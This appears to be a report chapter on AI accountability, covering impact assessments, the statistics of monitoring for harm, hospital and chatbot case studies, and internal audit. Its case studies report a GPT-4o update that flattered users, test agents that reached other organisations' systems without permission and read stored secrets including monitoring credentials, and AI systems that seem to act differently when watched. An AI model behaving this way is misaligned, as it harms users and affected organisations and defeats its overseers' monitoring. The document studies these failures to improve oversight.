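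Tests are more useful than impact assessments when someone has to block a model. A worse result than the previous model's is hard to explain away, whereas a manager can argue at length about whether an assessment should rate a harm "moderate" or "high". The two methods work best together, since an assessment can identify a harm worth testing for and a test can then show how often the model's behaviour might cause it.

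Zeff described the cancellation as rare among major developers. The cancellation shows that internal tests can stop a valuable product, but not how often harmful products pass them. OpenAI also chose the tests and the standard the model had to meet.

### Who decides what counts as an impact?

A company that writes its own impact assessment has the same freedom. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, a 2021 paper by Jacob Metcalf and colleagues, distinguishes harms, which happen to people, from impacts, which are measures an organisation constructs to represent those harms. An impact can fail to match the harm it represents, and whoever defines the impact has a good deal of control over what the organisation must answer for. In the Canadian hiring pilot, for example, the answer "little to no impact" on economic interests lowered the score, but it did not reduce the harm to any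 good candidate the tool marked down.

Andrew Selbst's 2021 article *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* explains why firms in particular might do this. Firms interpret their legal duties with the aim of making money and avoiding liability. They can therefore come to treat a duty to think about harm as a duty to produce documents that would look good in court. This can happen without bad faith, because if a firm's lawyers design the form, it will include the questions that lawyers worry about.

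Selbst still supports impact assessments. He argues that they can create records of what firms tested and decided, and that policymakers can learn from these records even if many firms comply half-heartedly. This is a good argument, but it depends on firms keeping candid records and on outsiders being able to read them. The team that filled in its templates retrospectively for clients left a misleading record, because a reader would assume that the team had considered those harms while it could still change the design. A dated draft from before the work began would be more useful than a polished final version.

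The evidence that assessments change designs is thin. Two months after their experiment, Nahar and colleagues wrote to 25 participants, and nine replied. The six who had seen sticky stories described changes such as stricter rules for labelling data, more checks before training and recruiting a wider range of people for data collection. Of the three who had seen plain stories, one had changed nothing, one had a vague intention to use AI more responsibly and one had plans but had not acted on them. People who had made changes were probably more likely to reply, and nobody checked the replies. The researchers concluded that the whole governance effort at the company they observed had had minimal impact.

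Canadian departments must publish their assessments, so Canada should provide better evidence. But outsiders cannot tell how fully departments comply by counting published assessments without a complete list of the systems that fall under the rules. Many government uses of AI do not involve decisions about people, so a missing assessment could mean either that a department broke the rules or that it never needed to do one.

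Outsiders can check the published answers for contradictions like the one in the hiring pilot, but even accurate answers may not tell them much. One student in the classroom study noticed that many of the mitigation questions in Canada's form were about whether a procedure existed. The department could write that procedure itself, and the form did not specify what it should contain. Another student wanted to see which answers would have produced a lower score. The student was trying to understand the scoring, but the same information would help an official who wanted to avoid an expert review.

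## How does continuous monitoring detect harm, and how much data does it need?

Monitoring compares the forecast made in an impact assessment with what happens. NIST, in guidance it is now revising, says monitoring can run "in real-time or at a specific frequency". A bank might check a fraud model every minute, while the employer in the hiring example might check its figures once a month. In both cases, someone has to choose what to record, and a harm that leaves no trace in the records can't be found later.

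### Five signals

| Signal | What the employer could record | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | The CVs that applicants upload | Drift, or a fault that garbles CVs | A change in what makes a good employee |
| **Outputs** | Scores and selections, by age band | A gap between groups | Whether the gap is justified |
| **Real-world outcomes** | How well new employees do their jobs | Scores that were too high | Good applicants whom the tool rejected |
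| **Patterns of use** | Which CVs recruiters open, and how often they overrule the score | Reliance on the tool that nobody approved | Why recruiters behave as they do |
| **Complaints and incidents** | Objections from applicants, problems that staff report | Harms that nobody thought to measure | People who do not know that software scored them |

To monitor inputs, engineers compare recent data with data from an earlier period. One common measure of the difference is the Population Stability Index (PSI). To calculate it, engineers sort the inputs into bands and add up (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share) across all the bands, where ln is the natural logarithm. A PSI of zero means that the shares have not changed. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) reports that financial firms typically treat a PSI above 0.2 as a significant shift, but that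 such rules of thumb have no theoretical basis or known error rates.

The rule can fail to flag changes that matter, because a small group can change a great deal with little effect on the index. If the share of applicants over 55 doubled from 5% to 10%, the PSI for the two age bands would be only 0.04. It would not reach 0.2 until the share was nearly 19%.

Some drift does not show up in the inputs. Covariate drift is a change in the inputs, such as more CVs from people changing careers, while concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Suppose the employer redesigns its warehouse jobs so that experience matters more than speed. The applicants and their CVs may stay much the same, but the tool now undervalues experienced people. Solozobov added artificial drift to about 590,000 payment transactions and ran several checks that did not use outcomes. Together, the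 checks detected covariate drift every time but missed concept drift that left the inputs unchanged.

Many changes in inputs are harmless, so an alert for each one would waste people's time. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes a method designed to flag only the changes that make a model worse. Its guarantees depend on certain assumptions, and its success varied from run to run.

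Outputs are quicker to check than outcomes. The employer can compare selection rates for older and younger applicants as soon as the tool has scored them. To compare error rates, such as the share of good candidates rejected in each group, it also needs to know which candidates were good. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies. A gap in selection rates can therefore be detected earlier than a gap in error rates, but it is weaker evidence that the tool is wrong.

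Patterns of use can show whether people rely on a system as its assessors expected. If recruiters never open a CV outside the top fifty, they are in effect rejecting the rest on the score alone. Participants in NIST's workshops also wanted to know who their users were, since the stakes change if those users are children or doctors. Rao and colleagues report that usage data seldom establishes what a user intended, and that staff who use AI through personal accounts are hard to monitor.

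Complaints can reveal harms but are a poor measure of how often they occur. Workshop participants expected that only unhappy people would respond to automated requests for feedback. If the hiring tool wrongly rejected 60 applicants over the age of 55 each year and one in a hundred of them complained, the employer would receive about one complaint every 20 months.

### From a log entry to a decision

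The selection rate for applicants over 55 illustrates how monitoring works. For each application, the employer needs a log of the date, the tool's version, the score, the applicant's age band and the result. If the tool logs the score and the employer's recruitment software logs the result, someone has to join the two records, and the vendor may hold one of them. A program then calculates the selection rate for each age band every month.

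The compliance officer sets a threshold in advance, for example a gap larger than chance would plausibly produce. If she waited for the figures, the recruitment managers could find a reason to excuse each bad month. Results close to a threshold still need care. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) examined whether numerical settings, such as the precision of a computer's arithmetic, could change the verdict of a fairness test. The settings changed 6 of the 17 verdicts that sampling error had left unsettled, and none of the 43 clear ones.

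When the gap crosses the threshold, the compliance officer receives an alert. She first looks for faults in the data, such as duplicate applications or missing ages. Then she checks whether older and younger people applied for the same jobs. Suppose the employer selects 36% of warehouse applicants and 18% of accountancy applicants, whatever their age. If two-thirds of younger applicants apply for warehouse jobs and two-thirds of older applicants apply for accountancy jobs, the overall selection rates will be 30% for younger applicants and 24% for older ones. The gap would then come entirely from the jobs each group applied for. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, warn of the same problem, known as Simpson's paradox, when researchers pool drug trials.

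If the gap remains within each type of job, she compares a sample of rejected CVs with selected ones that show similar experience. She then escalates the finding to someone who can suspend the tool, demand an explanation from the vendor and have recruiters reread the rejected applications. NIST also suggests giving affected people a way to contest results. The employer should decide who is responsible for each of these steps before the first alert. One workshop participant told NIST that it was unclear what the plan was after monitoring found an anomaly.

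### How long the hiring gap takes to show

Suppose now that everyone applies for the same job, and that the tool selects 30% of other applicants but only 24% of those over 55. In an average month, about 83 people over 55 apply and the tool selects 20 of them. Without the gap, it would select 25. The employer can't conclude much from a shortfall of five, because a tool with no gap would still select between about 17 and 33 of the 83 in 19 months out of 20.

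The amount of data the employer needs depends partly on how often it is willing to be wrong. The significance level is the chance that a test will indicate a gap when none exists. Power is the chance that it will detect a gap of a given size when there is one. Analysts often choose 5% and 80%. An online calculator, *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Compare 2 Proportions*, gives a formula for groups of unequal size, which in slightly simpler notation is:

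n = [p₁(1 − p₁)/k + p₂(1 − p₂)] × [(a + b)/(p₁ − p₂)]²

- n is the number of applicants over 55 that the employer needs.
- p₁ is the selection rate for other applicants, 0.30.
- p₂ is the selection rate for applicants over 55, 0.24.
- k is the number of other applicants for each applicant over 55. Since 5% of applicants are over 55, k is 95 ÷ 5 = 19.
- a is 1.96, the value from the normal distribution for a two-sided test at the 5% significance level.
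- b is 0.84, the corresponding value for 80% power.

The first bracket comes to 0.1935 and the squared bracket to about 2,180, so n is about 422. Only one in 20 applications comes from a person over 55, so the employer needs 8,440 applications in all, which takes five months. By then the tool will have rejected about 25 more older applicants than it would have at the younger group's selection rate. The employer will still have a one in five chance of missing the gap. Reducing that chance to one in ten would take nearly seven months of data.

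These figures are approximate. *Statistical primer* gives a slightly different formula for equal groups, and adapting it to these unequal groups raises the required number of older applicants to about 460.

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small number of older applicants, so more data on younger ones would hardly reduce it. If half of all applicants were over 55, about 1,700 applications, or one month's worth, would be enough. A vendor with ten customers like this employer could collect data on 422 older applicants in about two weeks if the customers shared their applicants' ages.

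The size of the gap matters even more.

| Selection rate for over-55s | Gap | Over-55 applicants needed | Time needed | Extra rejections of over-55s by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 12 points | 87 | 1 month | 10 |
| 24% | 6 points | 422 | 5 months | 25 |
| 27% | 3 points | 1,816 | 22 months | 54 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the time needed to detect it. About half as many people are harmed each month, so the total harmed before detection roughly doubles. A small bias can therefore harm more people than a large one before the employer has good evidence of it.

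Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calls this the "no-power" zone. For example, a hiring tool that rejects 70% of all applicants would reject all eight members of a small group about 6% of the time by chance. Because 6% is above the 5% significance threshold, the employer could not establish bias against that group at that threshold even if the tool rejected all eight.

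*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) points out that a report of "no significant gap" may mean that the tool treats the groups alike, that the check looked at the wrong features, or that the group was too small for the check to detect a gap. A monitoring report should therefore state the smallest gap that the check could reliably have found.

Checking more often helps only if the employer adjusts the test. If it ran a separate test each month at the 5% level, it would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year even if there were no gap. Solozobov mentions confidence sequences, a statistical method that remains valid however often analysts look at the data. These usually need more data than a single planned test.

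The employer would need to test any alarm threshold on its own past data, even one that worked elsewhere. Roy and colleagues used simulated patients with 16 diseases to test a monitor that adds up small deviations over time. Its false alarms and missed shifts depended much more on which set of patients the simulation had produced than on the disease, and a threshold they tuned on one set did not transfer reliably to another.

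### Rare harms

Suppose a vendor's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in 10,000 conversations. With a million conversations a day, that would be 100 cases a day, but a reviewer could read conversations for weeks without seeing one.

With one harmful conversation in every 10,000, reviewers must read about 30,000 randomly chosen conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful case, because the chance that all 30,000 are harmless is 0.9999^30,000, or about 5%. At a minute each, this would take 500 hours. The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise the harm when they see it.

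The same arithmetic helps interpret a search that finds nothing. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the "rule of three": if n people had no adverse events, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is 3/n. After 30,000 conversations without a case, the vendor could say that the harm probably occurs less than once in 10,000 conversations, but not that it never occurs. After a trial of 300 conversations without a case, it could rule out only rates above 1 in 100.

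Finding one case proves that the harm happens but is weak evidence of how often. One case in 30,000 conversations is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 5,400 to 1 in 1.2 million. Detecting a change takes far more data. If an update doubled the rate from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the vendor would need to review about 235,000 conversations from before the update and another 235,000 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

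### False alarms

The vendor could use an automated detector to choose which conversations people read. Suppose the detector flags 95% of harmful conversations (its sensitivity) and 1% of harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). Most of the flagged conversations would still be harmless, because only 100 in every million conversations are harmful.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
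| **Not flagged** | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| **Total** | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than one in a hundred alerts is real. The detector is still very useful, since reviewers would find 95 cases in about 170 hours of reading, whereas they would find about three in 500 hours of random sampling. But reviewers who have dismissed a hundred alerts in a row may stop reading carefully.

Greater sensitivity would barely help, because it could add at most five real cases to the queue. The vendor needs a much lower false-alarm rate. If it passed the flagged conversations through a second detector of the same quality, about 90 real cases and 100 false alarms would remain. This assumes the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if both are language models with similar training. Rao and colleagues report doubts about whether human reviewers can keep up with large systems, and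 uncertainty about how to combine human review with language models acting as judges.

The five cases that the detector misses are almost impossible to find by sampling because they are spread over nearly 990,000 conversations. Reviewers would have to read about 450,000 conversations for a 95% chance of finding at least one. In practice, the vendor would have to estimate sensitivity by planting known examples of harm in the data and counting how many the detector flags. The estimate would apply only to harms that resemble the planted ones.

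### What no threshold can fix

The calculations so far assume that the evidence is available, but it often arrives late. Customers report most card fraud days or weeks after the transaction, and a medical outcome may take years to appear. Solozobov calls this wait a "blind period". *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a mental health model whose performance declined. Monitors that did not use outcomes gave no reliable signal as the model's precision (the share of its positive predictions that were correct) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. A monitor that used outcomes detected the decline soon after it began if it received them immediately. With delays of months or years, which are realistic in mental health, it never detected the decline during the simulation.

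Some products estimate a model's accuracy from its confidence in its predictions before the outcomes are known. This works if outcomes that the model rates as 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Concept drift can make the model's confidence unreliable, and Solozobov notes that the accuracy estimates then tend to be too high.

In hiring, most outcomes are never observed. The employer may know after a year how well the people it hired do the job, but it will not learn how the people it rejected would have done. It could find out a little by interviewing a random 2% of the applicants the tool rejects, about 280 people a year. Only 15 of them would be over 55, so it should deliberately include more older applicants.

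An employer that never recorded ages also cannot compare age groups. It might guess ages from graduation dates, but wrong guesses would usually make the gap between groups look smaller. If 30% of the people it classed as over 55 were younger, a true gap of six points would appear as about four, and the employer would need more than twice as many applications to detect it. Hammad and colleagues describe the same effect in drug safety, where random errors in classifying patients tend to hide a drug's harms.

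Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. Roy and colleagues describe hospital models whose warnings may lead staff to move patients into intensive care early. Suppose such a model flags 100 patients, 80 of whom would deteriorate without extra care, and extra care prevents this in 40 of them. The other 40 still deteriorate, so only 40% of the warnings look correct in the records, although 80% were. If engineers retrain the model on these records without accounting for the extra care, it may give such patients lower risk scores, and some could miss the extra care they need.

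Acting on a tool's output can also make the tool look more accurate than it is. A manager who knows that a new employee scored highly may give that person better training and kinder reviews. The employer can reduce this effect by hiding the scores from managers. A hospital cannot withhold care from patients to test its model, but it can at least record what staff did after each warning. Participants at the NIST workshops raised the open question of how to monitor drift when people quickly act on what monitoring finds.

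### Privacy limits on logging

Better logs would solve some of these problems, but they also create a risk of harm. To look for a one-in-10,000 harm by random sampling, the chatbot vendor's staff would have to read 30,000 conversations, almost all of them harmless and some of them about users' health or relationships. Removing names may not protect users, because timestamps and details of activity can still identify people, as Rao and colleagues note. The vendor could instead give its staff only summaries that each cover many conversations. This would protect individuals better, but the summaries could easily omit a harm that affects one conversation in 10,000.

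Sharing logs along the supply chain adds legal obstacles. Logs may contain personal data that a company can't lawfully pass on without consent, and a vendor may have promised its business customers not to share their information. So the ten employers who together could have found the age gap in two weeks might each have to look for it alone.

The employer can limit the risk by recording age bands instead of birth dates and hiding them from recruiters. It can also delete old CVs and keep only the monthly totals, which are all the selection-rate test requires. But if it deletes CVs after three months and the test detects a gap in the fifth month, the compliance officer will have lost many of the rejected applications she needs to reread.

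## What has monitoring caught and missed in practice?

Many US hospitals use predictive models that they have never tested on their own patients, even though hospitals should be among the easiest places to monitor AI. They keep detailed records, learn many outcomes within days, and have staff who are used to asking whether a treatment works.

### Hospitals

A 2025 study in *Health Affairs* analysed 2,425 US hospitals' answers to a 2023 survey. About 65% used predictive models, most often to predict how an inpatient's health would develop, according to the University of Minnesota. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias, or about 40% and 29% of all hospitals that answered.

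About 79% of hospitals with predictive models had some from their electronic health records supplier, MedTech Dive reported, and hospitals that built their own were more likely to test them locally. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reported that local testing was also more common at hospitals with higher profit margins and at those in larger health systems. Patients need roughly the reverse, because hospitals that buy a model have more reason to test it than hospitals that built their own and know what went into it.

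Newer figures look better. The US government's health technology office found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% in 2023 (ASTP, 2025). Of those hospitals, 82% had checked for accuracy, 74% had checked for bias, and 79% had monitored models after introducing them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?*. The rise in accuracy checks from 61% to 82% may not be real, because the *Health Affairs* study counted only local evaluations and the newer survey may have counted others. ASTP also notes that fewer hospitals checked all or most of their models. Three-quarters said that several groups shared responsibility for evaluation, which could mean that review was thorough or that each group left the job to another.

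Neither survey shows what the hospitals found. The best-known case of such findings involves a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, sold the model, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

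In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of Epic's sepsis prediction model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. Across 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, the model had an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, it would have flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Epic objected that the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. That was a fair point about how to use the model, but it also meant that hospitals could learn little from Epic's published accuracy about how the model would perform without tuning.

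Finding this problem required comparing the model's predictions with patients' outcomes. Monitoring for drift would not have revealed it, because a model that performs poorly from the first day can stay equally poor for years.

Monitoring did work when conditions changed suddenly. Wong and other researchers reported in 2021 that in the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, the number of sepsis alerts at 24 US hospitals rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan's hospital turned the alerts off in April 2020. Staff could see the problem from a count of alerts, without outcome data.

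Epic overhauled the model in 2022. It changed the definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. That advice addresses the weakness Wong's team found, but it leaves more of the work to hospitals, including those with the least money and expertise.

A later study of the original model showed that a hospital can test a model's accuracy and still overestimate it. Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024) examined about 77,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole stay, but only 62% of the time when they counted predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The figure fell to 53% when they counted only predictions made before the first order for a blood culture, a test doctors request when they already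 suspect infection. Much of the apparent accuracy came from predictions made after doctors had begun to act.

An average can also hide a harm to a small group. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 sepsis patients a year, 50 of them on its cancer ward, and the model catches 70% of cases everywhere. Then a new treatment changes the cancer patients' blood results, and the model catches only 30% of cases on that ward. The hospital-wide rate falls only from 70% to 68%, which would probably not cause concern, but missed cases on the cancer ward rise from 15 a year to 35.

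Experiments with real drift show something similar. Ali Kore and colleagues (2024) tested a chest X-ray model on images from before and after Covid-19 appeared. Its overall accuracy hardly changed, although many of the new images showed a disease the model had never seen. Detectors that compared the images themselves could pick up the shift, but their success depended heavily on the number of images and on which patients were in the sample. Vallijah Subasri and colleagues (2025) retrained a model for predicting deaths at seven Toronto hospitals when a drift detector that did not need outcome data raised an alarm, and the model's performance during the pandemic improved. These results support monitoring inputs as well as accuracy, but they do not show that a detector would pick up the 20 extra missed cases on the cancer ward unless someone had decided to monitor the ward separately.

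### A chatbot that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It praised users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks made before the release. Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. Those who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers who talked to the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers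 working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but its release checks included no test for sycophancy.

Managers therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and a vague human objection, and they chose the numbers. OpenAI has since called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test results were weaker evidence than they looked, because the test relied heavily on whether users liked the updated model. One change in the update was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably made it more agreeable. A model trained on users' approval will tend to do well on a test that measures approval, so the test could not easily separate a better model from a more flattering one. The hiring example would have the same problem if the vendor trained its tool on recruiters' approval and then cited that approval as proof that the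 tool was fair.

OpenAI reversed the update quickly.

| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| **Thursday 24** | Began the release |
| **Friday 25** | Completed the release |
| **Sunday 27** | Concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and changed the model's standing instructions late that night |
| **Monday 28** | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

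OpenAI made the first correction about three days after the release began. It credits its monitoring of early use and internal signals, including feedback from users. But users were also posting examples of the flattery on social media that weekend, so it is hard to know how long internal monitoring alone would have taken. The harm was also unusually easy to spot, since anyone could see it by asking the chatbot about a bad business plan, whereas a slight rise in flattery might have lasted much longer.

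Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. It said it would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when user tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try certain updates early and to announce even small changes. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 suggests that it was by then willing to block a release over a model's behaviour.

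### Agents that left their test environments

An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as running code or using websites, to complete a task. In 2026, developers disclosed that agents being tested had gained access to other organisations' computer systems without permission. Monitoring caught some of these incidents much sooner than others.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed, and when | When those affected found out |
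|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's models at Hugging Face**, a platform for sharing AI models | July, with early signs inside OpenAI from about late May | Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion; OpenAI's security team also saw unusual activity | They found it themselves |
| **OpenAI's models at an Australian government health portal** | 18 June | OpenAI, in August | September |
| **Anthropic's models at three organisations** | The earliest in April | Anthropic, on 23–24 July | Anthropic sent notices on 27 July but could not reach one of them |

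Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion before anyone had publicly identified the cause, and OpenAI (2026) named its own models as the cause on 21 July. OpenAI had already received two warnings. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). About a month earlier, an internal team had seen agents using the internet when they were not supposed to. OpenAI left both warnings out of its July announcement but disclosed them in an August technical report, where it acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

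Axios reported that the agents also reached part of OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including the monitoring tool's credentials. A monitoring tool that a model can reach is a weaker safeguard than people would assume from its alerts.

The Australian case took longer. TechSpot dates the access to 18 June in *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). According to Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, OpenAI discovered the access in August, at least six weeks later, and told Australia in September through a general email address. That notice came weeks after the discovery. Smalley and Greig (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the agents entered a portal containing private information but did not open individuals'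 medical records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic found its incidents through a deliberate search, which it began two days after OpenAI's July announcement. Anthropic set out to review the records of 141,006 test runs in which a model might have had internet access. It found the first suspicious records on the first day and had identified all three incidents by the second. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them, and neither Anthropic nor the outside firm that supplied the tests had noticed. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed either.

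Only six of the 141,006 runs were involved, so a reviewer reading records at random would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Anthropic needed two days because it knew what to search for. It could have run much the same search in April, and it accepts that real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

Both companies had switched off some of the usual safeguards for these tests to measure what the models could do without them. This is a sensible way to measure a dangerous ability, but it means monitoring may be weakest when nobody yet knows how capable the model is. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of its review and said it would expand its monitoring of test records. OpenAI tightened its controls and later paused training of its most capable models, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*.

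The total number of incidents is unclear. Mills's unnamed sources said that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models took problematic steps. That figure includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most episodes had caused no known harm outside the companies. By early October, OpenAI had alerted more than 100 groups about its agents' activity, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026) reported that OpenAI's review covered about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the review had been slower than the company wanted.

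The order of discovery is perhaps the most worrying part. Hugging Face's security staff caught an intruder, OpenAI then reviewed more of its own models' past activity, and OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. If Hugging Face had been less alert, the other companies' records might have gone unread for much longer.

### What official bodies say is missing

NIST had heard about several of these weaknesses before the agent incidents became known. Its workshops in April and May 2025 brought together about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and Rao and colleagues also reviewed 87 papers. They did not test any monitoring methods, so their report is better evidence of what practitioners find difficult than of how often monitoring fails.

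Participants said they had no agreed standards for what to measure, no independently vetted tools, and no baselines for judging whether a system had got worse. They also described a shortage of qualified staff, which one participant thought could produce "blind spots and overconfidence". Monitoring costs money, and companies gain little from reporting their own incidents. One participant asked how anyone could trust internal monitoring of compliance when there were so many compliance failures.

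Two of the problems they raised fit the cases closely. One is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target, as user ratings did for GPT-4o. The other is the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data is easiest to get, which helps explain why a hospital might track a model's overall accuracy but never check its accuracy in the cancer ward. Rao and colleagues also warn that some AI systems seem to behave differently when monitored, which would make even a well-chosen measure misleading.

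However, NIST's report defines monitoring as starting once a system is in at least partial use. The agents in the Hugging Face and Australian health portal incidents were still being tested, and one of the models involved at Hugging Face was never meant for release. A developer could follow NIST's definition and still not monitor the period in which these incidents happened. If a model can act on real systems, monitoring has to begin with its first test.

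Medical regulators also have open questions about monitoring. In September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration asked the public how to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in real use, how to detect drift, and what should trigger a response. It had already authorised more than 1,000 of these devices. That is late to be asking such basic questions, but asking them is better than assuming that manufacturers have answered them.

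### Absent, unread or overruled

Sometimes monitoring missed a problem because nobody was measuring it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and a hospital that never tested the sepsis model had no figure for its accuracy, though it could have calculated one from its patient records. Adding a test can fix this, but only after somebody has thought of the harm.

Anthropic had the evidence in its records for up to three months before anyone read it, and more logging would only have added to the unread records. The company needed an automated search for a few events that should never happen, such as internet access from a sealed test, and a person responsible for acting on the results. This takes much less work than trying to recognise every kind of misbehaviour, and the failure is probably the easiest of these to fix.

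OpenAI's staff read the alert of 27 June, and its managers heard the testers' doubts about GPT-4o. Better detection would not have helped in either case, because the people with authority to stop had the warning and decided to continue. One remedy is to require a written reason and a second person's agreement before anyone overrules a warning about a serious harm. In the hiring example, the head of recruitment could then no longer dismiss a gap in selection rates without someone else's agreement.

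These decisions can seem worse in hindsight than they were, because staff on call correctly dismiss many alerts and the public hears only about the ones they should have acted on. OpenAI does not say how often its testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well. If it recorded every warning it overruled and what happened next, it could learn whether managers were usually right to trust the numbers over the testers or had been lucky until April 2025.

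## What does internal audit examine, and how is an audit carried out?

Monitoring is of little use if nobody reads the logs, or if staff can dismiss a warning without explaining why. Internal auditors look for such failures. They pick a control the organisation relies on, find out how it should work and test whether it worked that way. The control might be a developer's release test or an employer's rule about when recruiters may ignore a score.

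### The mandate

Internal auditors get their authority to examine colleagues' records from the board. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), which took effect in January 2025, the chief audit executive writes a charter and the board approves it. The charter sets out the internal audit function's mandate (its authority, role and responsibilities), the scope of its work and its reporting lines.

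The board also approves the audit plan and budget, and works with senior managers to give auditors unrestricted access to data, records, people and property. The chief audit executive may report to the chief executive on administrative matters, but should meet privately with the board at least once a year. She must also confirm to the board each year that internal audit is still independent, and report anything that may have compromised its independence.

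The standards allow some weak mandates. A charter can limit auditors to part of the organisation or to its financial statements. The employer's auditors would then have no authority to examine the hiring tool until the board changed the charter. If a firm has no board, its head can count as the board, so an auditor at a small vendor might report to the person who decided to sell the tool.

### The annual plan

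Auditors can't check everything, so they plan their work around the largest risks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains how a developer of the most advanced models could do this. The auditors would study the company's aims, rate its risks, list the teams and processes that control those risks, and then propose a plan to the board.

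One risk in the example is that outsiders use a model to carry out a catastrophic cyberattack. The auditors trace how this could happen and note each point where a control should prevent it: the test for dangerous abilities, the decision to release the model, the filter that blocks harmful answers, the monitoring for misuse and the response to an incident. Each control could be audited. The sample plan allots 100 working days each to the test and the filter, and 80 to incident response.

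The standards require a new risk assessment at least once a year, and the accompanying guidance recommends a review every quarter. Gomez and colleagues show why a year can be too long. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks that used its model. In November, it disclosed a campaign in which AI had done 80–90% of the work. Updating the audit plan also takes far fewer resources than doing more audits, because it mostly requires the chief audit executive's time.

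However, auditors schedule no time for a risk that nobody has listed, and they compile the list partly from management's own risk reports. At the employer, the hiring tool would compete with payroll and data security for the auditors' time. If the recruitment team's impact assessment had rated the tool as low-risk, the auditors might reasonably leave it for two or three years, the usual interval for low-risk areas. A mistake in the first layer could therefore delay the third-layer audit that might find it.

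### Models, systems and governance

Gomez and colleagues divide audits of AI developers into three levels. The hiring examples in the table are additions to their scheme.

| Level | What auditors examine | Example at the vendor or employer | What they cannot tell from this level alone | How fast findings go out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | What the model does, and whether tests and filters are reliable | Does the vendor's test for age bias use realistic CVs? | Whether an intruder could steal the model | Fast |
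| **System** | Access rights, logs, monitoring and incident response | Does the monthly comparison include every applicant? | How often the model behaves harmfully | At a moderate pace |
| **Governance** | Who makes decisions, what they know and who can object | Can the head of recruitment dismiss an alert alone? | Whether the technical controls work | Slowly |

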